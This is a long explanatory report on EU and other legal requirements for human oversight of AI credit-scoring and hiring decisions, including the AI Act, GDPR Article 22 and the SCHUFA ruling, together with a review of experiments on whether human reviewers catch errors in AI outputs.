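This duty is stricter than the general one on staff knowledge. The AI Omnibus softened Article 4, so companies must now only "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy, and the European Union added that they need not guarantee any particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems, by contrast, must have the competence their task requires. Article 26(5) treats banks as meeting their duty to monitor the system if they follow the governance rules in financial services law, but that concession does not extend to Article 26(2).

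It is less clear how an authority would check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight works. With a checklist, an authority could confirm that the model has an override button and that every officer took a course. In an experiment, it could add files with known errors to the officers' queue and count how many they catch. The checklist takes far fewer resources, but a bank could pass it even if its officers never override anything.

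### The draft standard on human oversight

prEN 18229-3, which is still a draft, is supposed to supply the technical detail. It is the third part of the series whose first part covers logging. CEN intends it mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Germany's standards institute published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its catalogue entry.

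Its published contents list divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Because the list includes retrospective review, it supports the view that Article 14 does not require a person to approve every decision in advance. For the credit model, the three measures could be a weekly check of past refusals, a warning that sends an unusual application to an officer, and a supervisor who watches the refusal rate throughout the day.

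Several other headings concern problems that a vendor might prefer to leave to its customers:

- CEN has a clause on "overload and conflict", and another on how quickly people would have to react. Both are relevant to an officer with hundreds of cases.
- The draft sets conditions for leaving measures to the deployer and limits on the risk that remains. These could stop a vendor from answering every design problem with a line in the instructions.
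- It has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. A serious test would go beyond Article 14's wording, which mentions only awareness.
- Disregarding, overriding and reversing an output each have their own functional requirements, as does the transition to a safe state.

Remote biometric identification has the longest set of requirements for a single use. They include technical means to prevent anyone from acting on an unreviewed match, and mechanisms to keep the reviewers independent of each other. Headings alone don't show how strict the requirements will be, since a clause on testing for automation bias could require trials with real loan officers or only a paragraph in the technical documentation.

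Once the EU cites the finished standard, the standard can support a presumption that the model meets Article 14, but not that the bank has met Article 26(2). Vendors that want guidance sooner can read the human oversight guideline from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor. The guideline is based on a June 2024 text of the Act.

### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

The GDPR restricts how a company makes decisions about people, whether or not the software counts as AI, and it already applies to every credit model in use. Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as amended, leaves the GDPR in place, so even a well-designed override button does not make an automated refusal lawful.

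Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. According to the law firm TLT, a company may take such a decision only if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. The Court of Justice treats this right as a prohibition in principle. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the law firm Bristows, points out that people therefore don't have to invoke it.

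The rights in Article 22(3) to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision apply when a company relies on contract or consent. If a law authorises the decision, that law has to provide suitable safeguards itself.

None of the exceptions clearly covers an ordinary loan refusal. Automation is convenient for the bank but probably not necessary, since loan officers assessed applications long before credit models existed. Consent must be freely given, and an applicant who can get a loan only by agreeing to an automated decision has little choice. A bank could make a much better case for consent if it also offered assessment by a loan officer, on the same terms and without a long wait.

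### When the score is the decision

A bank might hope to avoid Article 22 by having an officer sign each refusal. The leading CJEU case on how far this works is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, because it considered the details a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision about OQ, since the lender was responsible for accepting or rejecting the application. Hesse's data protection authority declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

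Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, separates the three conditions in Article 22(1): there must be a decision, it must be solely automated, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court had to decide whether SCHUFA's scores were decisions at all, since nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced them automatically or that Article 22 covers refusing credit. It held that calculating a score is an automated decision when the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

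The Court's reasoning was partly practical. If only the lender's final step counted as the decision, the credit agency could say that it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen. OQ would then have received no explanation from either company, despite having rights against both.

The ruling depends heavily on its facts. The Court accepted the Wiesbaden court's account that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that human involvement made no difference as long as people followed the score nearly every time. The judgment does not give a percentage, and the phrase "rely heavily" in Boardman and Lölfing's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* is no more precise.

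A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous evidence. Suppose that officers refuse 97 of every 100 applicants who score below 600. They may be deferring to the model, or they may have read each file and found that 97 applicants could not afford the loan, and the three approvals don't show which. Files that contradict the score, for example because the model misread a payslip, would be more revealing. If officers refuse those applicants too, the score is determining the decision.

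In the roof-loan case, the bank runs a purchased model on its own applicants, so it both calculates the score and uses it. The Court's reasoning still applies, because whether a signature adds anything to a score doesn't depend on who calculated the score. If the vendor only supplies software, or runs the model on the bank's instructions, the bank remains responsible under Article 22. If the vendor runs its own scoring service and decides how to use applicants' data, it is in much the same position as SCHUFA.

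### What makes human involvement meaningful

The main regulatory test predates *SCHUFA*. The EU's data protection authorities set it out in guidelines on automated decision-making, which their joint body, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed in 2018. Under the guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing a human role. If an employee routinely applies the software's results without any real influence on the outcome, the decision is still solely automated. Human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The guidelines also call for companies to record in their data protection impact assessment how much people contribute and at what stage.

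The same guidelines set a similar standard for reviews after the decision. The reviewer should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new the applicant sends. If the bank's complaints desk only checks that the model returned 540, it has not provided the human intervention that Article 22(3) requires.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal was similarly strict with Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber pointed to employees who had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their role little more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as solely automated.

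The GDPR test and Article 26(2) of the AI Act both cover the reviewer's authority and competence. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, suggests that companies take cues from the GDPR when planning oversight under the AI Act. This is good advice, but Article 26(2) concerns whom the bank appoints and how it equips them, while the GDPR test also depends on what the reviewer did with this applicant's file. A well-trained officer who signs the refusal without reading it therefore satisfies much of Article 26(2) but fails the GDPR test.

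The guidelines set no minimum reading time or override rate. A fixed override rate would be a bad idea, because officers could meet it by reversing sound decisions at random. But without any figures, a bank learns whether its review was meaningful only when an authority or court examines it.

### The proposal to reword Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including Article 22, in the same package as the AI Omnibus but in a separate bill. The bill would have replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may take them. It would also have changed the contract exception so that a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it instead.

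European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, opposed the plan, arguing that the new necessity test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards (EDRi, 2026). By March the structural change seemed to have disappeared from the member states' first compromise text, and EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating position dated 22 June, again described Article 22 as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. But its recital 38 kept the change to the contract exception, which clarifies that a company may automate a decision that a person could also take.

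The change to the contract exception matters far more than the other change, which would list the only permitted cases. That list would have much the same effect as the current law, because the Court already treats Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions. Under the existing guidelines, an automated decision is not necessary for a contract if the company has an effective but less intrusive way to reach it, which makes the contract exception hard for lenders to use. The proposed wording would remove their main obstacle. Its supporters can fairly say that people who apply for a small loan online often want an answer within seconds, and that the right to human intervention would remain. But that right helps only applicants who know about it and ask, so more errors would go uncorrected.

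The bill is still some way from becoming law. Member states had been due to agree their position at the end of June, but a group led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Czech trade association AAVIT. They reached agreement on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Ranking*, by the privacy group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 parliamentary amendments to the data protection and cookie rules. Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027 and can then start negotiating with the member states, according to Rudl's German news report *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Until a new text takes effect, the current Article 22 applies.

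### Three versions of the refusal

Suppose first that the software compares the applicant's score with the cut-off and sends a refusal within seconds, with nobody at the bank involved. The AI Act permits this if the bank follows the vendor's instructions and a competent person monitors the model and can reverse its results or stop it. Under the GDPR, the refusal is a solely automated decision and is unlawful unless an exception applies. Under the current guidelines, the bank would struggle to show that automation was necessary for the contract. If the Commission's wording became law before March 2028, the bank would have a much stronger case, but it would still have to provide human intervention if the applicant asked for it.

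Now suppose that a clerk confirms 400 refusals a day, which leaves 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without breaks. The 23 minutes between the score and the refusal then show very little about how long the clerk spent on the roof-loan application, because it could have spent nearly all of that time waiting behind 18 others. If the clerk sees only the score and a "confirm" button, the refusal is solely automated under the guidelines, and *SCHUFA* supports the same conclusion. The bank probably also breaches Article 26(2), since the clerk lacks the authority and support needed for oversight. The vendor may have complied fully with Article 14 if it supplied a file view and an override function that the bank switched off.

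A glance from the clerk does not help the bank under Article 22, even if most of the 400 cases are hopeless, because the clerk still has no influence on the result. The clerk may even leave the bank worse off than full automation. Besides paying the clerk, the bank may believe that Article 22 does not apply. It may then not look for a valid exception or set up a proper review for people who object, which it could do if it knew that its refusals were automated.

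In the third version, the officer handles perhaps 20 applications a day, can open the whole file and phone the applicant, and can approve a loan against the score without asking permission. The officer reads that the applicant spends 44% of income on existing repayments, considers whether anything offsets this, and refuses. This officer meets the description in Article 26(2), and the refusal is probably not solely automated, even though it matches the score. But if the bank's officers had followed the model in every one of a thousand files, an authority would have reason to doubt that they use their power to overrule it, and the bank would need records of their reasoning to address that doubt.

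In this third version, the officer's involvement takes the refusal outside Article 22, so the applicant loses the GDPR right to demand human intervention, even though the officer may have made a mistake. Consumer credit law still lets the applicant ask the lender to review both the creditworthiness assessment and the decision, under the same provision that entitles them to an explanation, Article 18(8) of Directive (EU) 2023/2225. A rejected job applicant, by contrast, may depend on the employer's goodwill for a review.

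## Does human review catch wrong decisions?

The law calls for a reviewer roughly like a loan officer who has enough time, the whole file and the power to approve a loan against the score. Researchers have tested whether recruiters, bankers, doctors and paid volunteers notice when software is wrong. Reviewers catch some errors, miss many others, and add new ones by overruling correct outputs. Much depends on whether the reviewer has information that the software lacks.

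### The assumption behind oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 such policies. He concluded that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot. He also argued that promising oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and for vendors to avoid blame. In a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) concluded that under the AI Act, then still a proposal, human oversight should be tested and should not be relied on where it fails.

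The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

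When people were better at a task than the AI, the combination outperformed both, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment, an AI recognised fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. When the same researchers switched to pictures of birds, the AI scored 73%, people 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to distrust the AI.

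This is awkward for a bank, which presumably bought its credit model because it predicts repayment better than the bank's officers do. But the results varied greatly between experiments, and review has purposes besides improving average performance. Officers might slightly lower a bank's overall accuracy and still prevent some discriminatory refusals. Two later experiments tested whether reviewers prevent discrimination.

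### Biased advice in lending and hiring

The experiment closest to the loan case comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public do sums for five minutes and decide how much of a small investment to return to a lender. They then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while a "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

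In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were each shown 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. Some had advice from the fair model, some had advice from the generic model and some had none. The researchers told those with advice which model it came from, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

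The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. Without advice, they tended to favour women. With advice from the fair model, they no longer did, and with advice from the generic model, which favoured men, they discriminated against women. The generic model also biased their choices against Italians, and the fair model did not remove the nationality bias.

Yet even when the model clearly preferred one applicant, these reviewers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. That label doesn't quite fit, because the reviewers rejected much of the advice but still absorbed some of its bias. The stakes were only a few euros, so the effect may differ in size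 in a real bank. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

Americans who screened CVs followed biased advice much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues gave 528 people recruited online four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Four candidates had similar qualifications, and two of these were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified. The analysis covered 1,526 of these choices.

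University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that, for high-status jobs, people who saw no recommendations chose mostly white candidates about 49% of the time. The figure rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only the white candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only the others. When the simulated AI copied the milder bias that real language models had shown in ranking CVs, people's choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases," the lead author said. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them in some conditions.

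The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so following the AI did not lower the quality of the candidates chosen, and no single choice was clearly a mistake. The bias was visible only across many choices. This makes the test hard but realistic, since an officer who sees one refused loan can rarely tell whether the model discriminates.

Rejecting the unqualified candidate was an easier test. The AI never recommended this person, but participants chose them in 345 of 2,300 trials, or 15%. The researchers took these choices as signs of inattention and excluded the trials. A bank cannot exclude its inattentive reviewers' decisions in the same way, because they apply to real applications.

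It is unclear why the Europeans resisted advice that the Americans copied. The Europeans were professionals with their own preferences, while the Americans were mostly people with little hiring experience, choosing between similar candidates under time pressure. Few other studies can help explain the difference, and Kaya and Bogers (2026) still describe experiments comparing the fairness of human, AI and combined decisions as scarce.

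### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to act on its advice when that advice is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Bank staff would probably also correct fewer errors if overriding a score took more work than accepting it.

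Better software can make human review worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argued that people have less reason to stay attentive as an AI improves, and tested this on 181 professional recruiters who reviewed 44 CVs. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applicants less accurately. If a vendor improves its software from version 3.1 to 3.2, the bank's review could therefore become weaker even if the review procedure stays the same.

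An officer who sees only the model's inputs has no independent information to check them against. The officer might notice an absurd input, but if the credit agency has wrongly recorded a late payment, the officer reads the same false record as the model and has no reason to doubt it. A second opinion is most useful when it goes wrong in different cases from the first. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of people and AI models did best because their errors differed. An officer who starts with the score of 540 and the model's data is much less independent.

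The best evidence on time pressure comes from a large Chinese bank whose loan officers had no AI. *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used timestamps from about 146,000 retail loan applications, which the bank's software had distributed among officers. Compared with the quietest days, officers on the busiest days spent about 53% less time on applicants of lower social status and 38% less on those of higher status. Approval rates for the lower-status group fell by 39% to 45% relative to their average, depending on how the researchers defined status. Rates for the higher-status group did not fall significantly.

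The researchers could not tell which refused applicants would have repaid, so could not count the wrong refusals. Still, the pattern is worrying for any system that gives the same number of officers more cases, because the applicants who most need careful review may lose the most attention.

Human reviewers can bring their own prejudices to a decision. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, Germans favoured German applicants and Italians favoured Italian ones. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices as much with AI advice as without it. A bank that installs a fair model but lets officers override it freely may therefore reintroduce the discrimination the model was meant to remove. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

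In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI left each person with six, four, two or one of the possible actions. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People left with one action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, and also felt they had understood less and contributed less to it.

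How responsible people feel doesn't show how well they review decisions. The single-option group made the best decisions in the earlier emergencies because the AI had removed all the wrong answers. The experiment is more relevant to accountability. A clerk who can only press "confirm" is in much the same position as that group, but the bank's records will list the clerk as the person who refused the loan. If the refusal turns out to be unlawful, the clerk can easily be blamed for a decision the bank's software had already made.

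### When review improves decisions

*The Power of Disagreement* describes a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The evaluators had either limited or rich information, and only some saw the algorithm's reasons. Joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone. Based on the 2024 meta-analysis, one would not expect this result when the algorithm is strong.

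Tian Lu, one of the researchers, said in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that following the algorithm was usually right. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. The gains came from a few cases in which evaluators noticed that the algorithm's reasons contradicted each other or did not fit the applicant. In the roof-loan case, an officer might grow suspicious if the model gave nine years in the same job as a reason to refuse. Seeing the reasons hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed, but it helped them disagree in the right cases. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

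*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller benefit in everyday lending. It examined 18,490 small-business loans that 24 officers at a Chinese lender approved in 2024. The lender had relied on AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought officers back to make the final decisions. Officers met each applicant online for about 30 minutes before deciding.

On average, the officers' changes to the AI's terms added profit worth about 0.2% of the amount lent, but they reduced profit in about 43% of loans. Officers added more profit when they recorded information that the AI lacked, such as whether the borrower's family would help or why the borrower was involved in a lawsuit. They added less during peak hours, when they shared a home town with the borrower, or when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues.

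These figures depend on an estimate of what each loan would have earned on the AI's terms. The data also exclude rejected applicants, and profit is a poor measure of whether the lender treated people fairly. But the study suggests that a bank should pay for half-hour interviews with applicants rather than second reviews of the same file, because interviews can produce new facts that rereading the file often can't.

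The value of human involvement varies even within lending. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment comparing human and algorithmic underwriting of car loans. The algorithm earned 10.2% more profit with a 6.8% lower default rate, though the two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. Because the experiment compared people with software, it does not show what underwriters would have added by reviewing the algorithm's decisions.

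### Remedies that researchers have tested

One remedy is to make reviewers decide before they see the AI's output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021, cited in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, 2026) tested this on 199 people, along with designs that made them wait for the AI's advice or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simply adding explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a bank should expect complaints from its officers.

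Deciding first does not guarantee a better result. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed seven medical datasets in which clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The final decisions were more accurate than both the clinicians' first diagnoses and the AI's answers in only three of the seven. In the other four, the AI alone was more accurate than the clinicians alone, which is consistent with the meta-analysis.

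For knee scans, when the radiologist was at first wrong and the AI was right, the radiologist switched to the correct answer in only 46 of 284 cases. Deciding first had protected the radiologists' independence, but it had also given them an opinion to defend. Having officers decide first may still be worthwhile for a bank if the main danger is that they approve whatever the model returns.

In the meta-analysis, showing how confident the AI is made no significant difference on average. A confidence figure is useful only if it is low when the model is wrong and the reviewer responds by checking more carefully. Campagner and colleagues suggest going further and having the system give no advice when the risk of an unusual error is too high, so that the officer has to assess the application without it.

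Training may also help reviewers catch wrong decisions. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a test of unconscious associations between race and status before they screened CVs. This raised the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by about 13%, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases where the output is known to be wrong. Airports do something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into the scans that security staff check. A bank could plant errors to check whether its officers are paying attention, but there is little evidence yet on whether this makes loan officers or recruiters better at finding real errors.

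### Do explanations help?

Explanations, like confidence figures, made no significant difference on average in the meta-analysis, probably because they help in some cases and do harm in others. An explanation can reveal that the model relied on a false fact, or it can make a wrong score sound reasonable. Campagner and colleagues point to a growing body of research in which people deferred more because the explanations were persuasive. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw how much each characteristic, including gender, had contributed to an applicant's grade, and the bias still influenced their choices.

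The lending experiments suggest that explanations work when reviewers also have a large amount of information about the applicant. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang found that evaluators at an Asian microloan company made significantly better decisions when they had both, and that the combination also reduced gender bias. An officer with a full file can check an explanation such as "two late payments" against bank statements, which isn't possible with only the score and the explanation.

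The content of the explanation may matter too. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a benefit from explanations about fairness in simulated parole decisions. A bank's loan officer might learn from such an explanation that the model refuses reliable self-employed borrowers unusually often. The officer could not learn this from one applicant's file, however carefully the vendor explained the score of 540.

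### What a bank could measure

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is the easiest measure to calculate and the easiest to misread. Two of the datasets that Campagner and colleagues published have almost the same override rate and very different results:

| | Knee MRI scans | Spinal X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions | 1,548 | 288 |
| AI alone correct | 80% | 78% |
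| Override rate | 29% | 28% |
| Overrides that corrected an AI error | 45% | 69% |
| Final decisions correct | 77% | 88% |

The doctors who read knee scans overruled the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so their review lowered accuracy by three percentage points. Review by the doctors who read spinal X-rays raised accuracy by ten points. The two groups had similar override rates, so those rates alone would not have shown this difference.

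The reverse measure, how often people agree with the AI, has the same weakness. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* uses it to measure automation bias, but a person who agrees with a correct recommendation has made no mistake.

The accuracy of overrides is much more informative. If an officer approves a loan against the score, the bank eventually learns whether the borrower repays, but a confirmed refusal leaves no repayment data. The bank could partly solve this by giving a random sample of refused applications to a second officer who sees neither the score nor the first decision. It could also lend to a small random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse. This costs money when they default, but it is the most direct way to find out how many refusals were wrong.

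Planted errors, such as invented applications in which the model has misread a payslip, are cheaper, but the bank needs enough of them to estimate the detection rate precisely. If officers catch 10 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. If they catch 100 out of 200, the range narrows to between 43% and 57%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because catching an obvious error, such as an income of minus €2,500, is little evidence that officers would catch a realistic one.

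The test should include correct refusals, because an officer who reverses 18 of 20 wrong refusals may also reverse 60 of 100 correct ones. For this purpose, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people tell good cases from bad ones and how readily they say yes. In its experiment, AI recommendations made people more willing to say yes but left their overall performance the same, so a bank that tracked only accuracy would have missed the change.

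Time per case is worth recording if the bank measures how long the officer had the file open. A very short time is good evidence that nobody read the file, but a long time is only weak evidence of reading. The Chinese bank's data suggest that comparing groups of applicants on busy and quiet days is more useful.

The bank would have to repeat all these measurements, because reviewers' habits change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky judges, who adjusted their decisions to a new risk-scoring tool but later drifted back towards their old habits. Loan officers who catch most of the planted errors in the month after their training may catch far fewer two years later.

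## How do rules outside the EU differ?

If the vendor also sells its credit model outside the EU, a refused applicant's rights depend on where the bank is and, in some places, on how much the loan officer contributed. Six regimes show the range:

| Regime | Records | Documentation | Explanation | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal credit law (in force) | Application file, 25 months | Statistical validation if the model scores age | Specific main reasons | No right to it |
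| Colorado (from 1 January 2027) | Proof of compliance, three years | Vendor informs the bank | Description within 30 days | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| California (main duties from 1 January 2027) | Risk assessments, at least five years | Risk assessment | On request | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions |
| UK (new rules since February 2026) | Proof of compliance, no fixed period | Impact assessment for risky processing | Information about automated decisions | On request, for solely automated decisions |
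| South Korea (since January 2026) | Proof of safety measures, five years | Risk and user protection plans | Main criteria, where feasible | People supervise the system |
| Canada, federal departments (in force) | Record of decisions | Published impact assessment | Depends on impact level | A person decides at Levels III and IV |

None of the six has a close equivalent of Article 12 of the AI Act, which requires the vendor to build automatic logging into the model. They mostly require organisations to keep proof of compliance, and leave organisations to work out what the software must log to provide that proof.

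### Specific reasons under US credit law

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, but lenders there have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to send an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to get them.

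Under Regulation B, a lender may not explain a refusal only by citing its internal policies or saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. A letter that gave only the score of 540 and the cut-off of 600 would therefore be unlawful. When a score leads to the refusal, the reasons must relate to facts that the model scored, and the lender must include every principal reason. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

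Under the commentary, the lender can also choose the reasons by comparing the applicant with everyone who applied, or with those who scored at or just above the cut-off, and picking the facts on which the applicant fell furthest behind. With the three-fact scorecard for the roof loan, comparison with the average applicant gives existing repayments (70 points behind) and late payments (30 points behind) as the reasons. The choice of comparison group can change the reasons, as it does with SHAP, so the lender has some freedom over which ones it gives.

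These notices can give an applicant less information than the Court of Justice required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The lender does not have to explain how or why a fact counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is an acceptable reason even though the applicant can't tell from it whether the problem was too short a time or something else. The lender also does not have to mention that repayments of €800 would have raised the score to 600.

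But the duty applies to every refusal, whether software or an officer made it, so nobody has to argue about whether human involvement was meaningful. Applicants can also sue lenders that break the rules. If the refusal relies on a credit agency's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency and tell applicants about their rights to a free copy of the report and to dispute errors in it. That may be the most useful part of the letter for someone whose report wrongly shows a late payment.

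### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, delayed its start from February to June 2026, and then replaced it before it applied. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the replacement as a framework of transparency, documentation and consumer rights. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, including those on loans. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and its duties start on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

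The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires the vendor to tell the bank the model's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, and to explain how to monitor the model and review its results. These disclosures resemble the instructions for use under Article 13 of the AI Act, but are far shorter than the technical documentation in Annex IV. The vendor and the bank must each keep proof of compliance, which may include the model's version number, for at least three years.

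The bank must give notice that it uses the model, and can do so publicly, close to the application form. After a refusal, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the model's role in plain language. The applicant can then ask for details such as the model's name and version and the sources of the personal data. The applicant can also have wrong data corrected, but not the score itself.

Colorado does not expressly require the bank to list the main reasons for a refusal, so applicants still depend on the federal notice for those reasons. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026) notes that the law was written with the expectation that Colorado's disclosures and the federal notice would align. But a federal notice satisfies Colorado's disclosure rules only if it also contains what Colorado requires. An ordinary federal notice does not mention the model's role, so the bank would have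 to add that.

The state's definition of "meaningful human review" is more precise than anything in the AI Act. The reviewer needs training, the authority to override the decision, and enough information to understand the model's limitations and the principal factors behind the result. The reviewer must also consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and must not default to the system's output. For the roof loan, primary evidence would presumably include the payslip itself, not just the income figure the model read from it, so the reviewer could notice if the model had misread it.

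The right is weaker than the definition suggests, because the bank has to offer such a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A bank might argue that an hour of an officer's time is unreasonable for a small loan. The applicant cannot sue under the new law to test that argument, because only the attorney general can enforce that law. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation first if a fix seems possible. Applicants can still bring discrimination claims under other laws.

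Colorado was still writing the detailed rules this autumn. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) is a response to the 6 October draft from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The state had promised to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw objects that this promise does not bind the attorney general, and asks for at least twelve months after the final rules are published. Businesses can fairly complain about rules that arrive weeks before they apply, but another year would extend a wait that began in 2024.

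### California and the officer who signs

California's regulations under its consumer privacy law, which the state privacy agency's board approved on 24 July 2025, take the opposite approach to human involvement. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making (Joglekar, Mushahwar and Wagner, 2025, *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope*). To meet the test for human involvement, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

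Under this test, California's rules would treat refusals as automated when the clerk confirms 400 of them a day, but would not apply when the officer reads each file and can approve a loan against the score. Colorado's rules cover both cases, because the score affects the outcome in each.

Where California's rules apply, they give people more rights. Before using the technology, the business must explain how it works, what role humans play and what happens to those who opt out. Afterwards, people can ask how the technology processed their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. The business must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, with exceptions that include some hiring and admissions tools. It must separately assess privacy risks.

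The roof-loan applicant would probably gain little from California's rules, even though they cover lending decisions. The underlying privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which includes most of what a bank collects for a consumer loan. It also exempts businesses below all three of its thresholds, including one for annual revenue of about $28 million. A job applicant at a large company is more likely to benefit.

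### Federal attempts to override the states

In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and six months later ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) found that states were regulating AI more.

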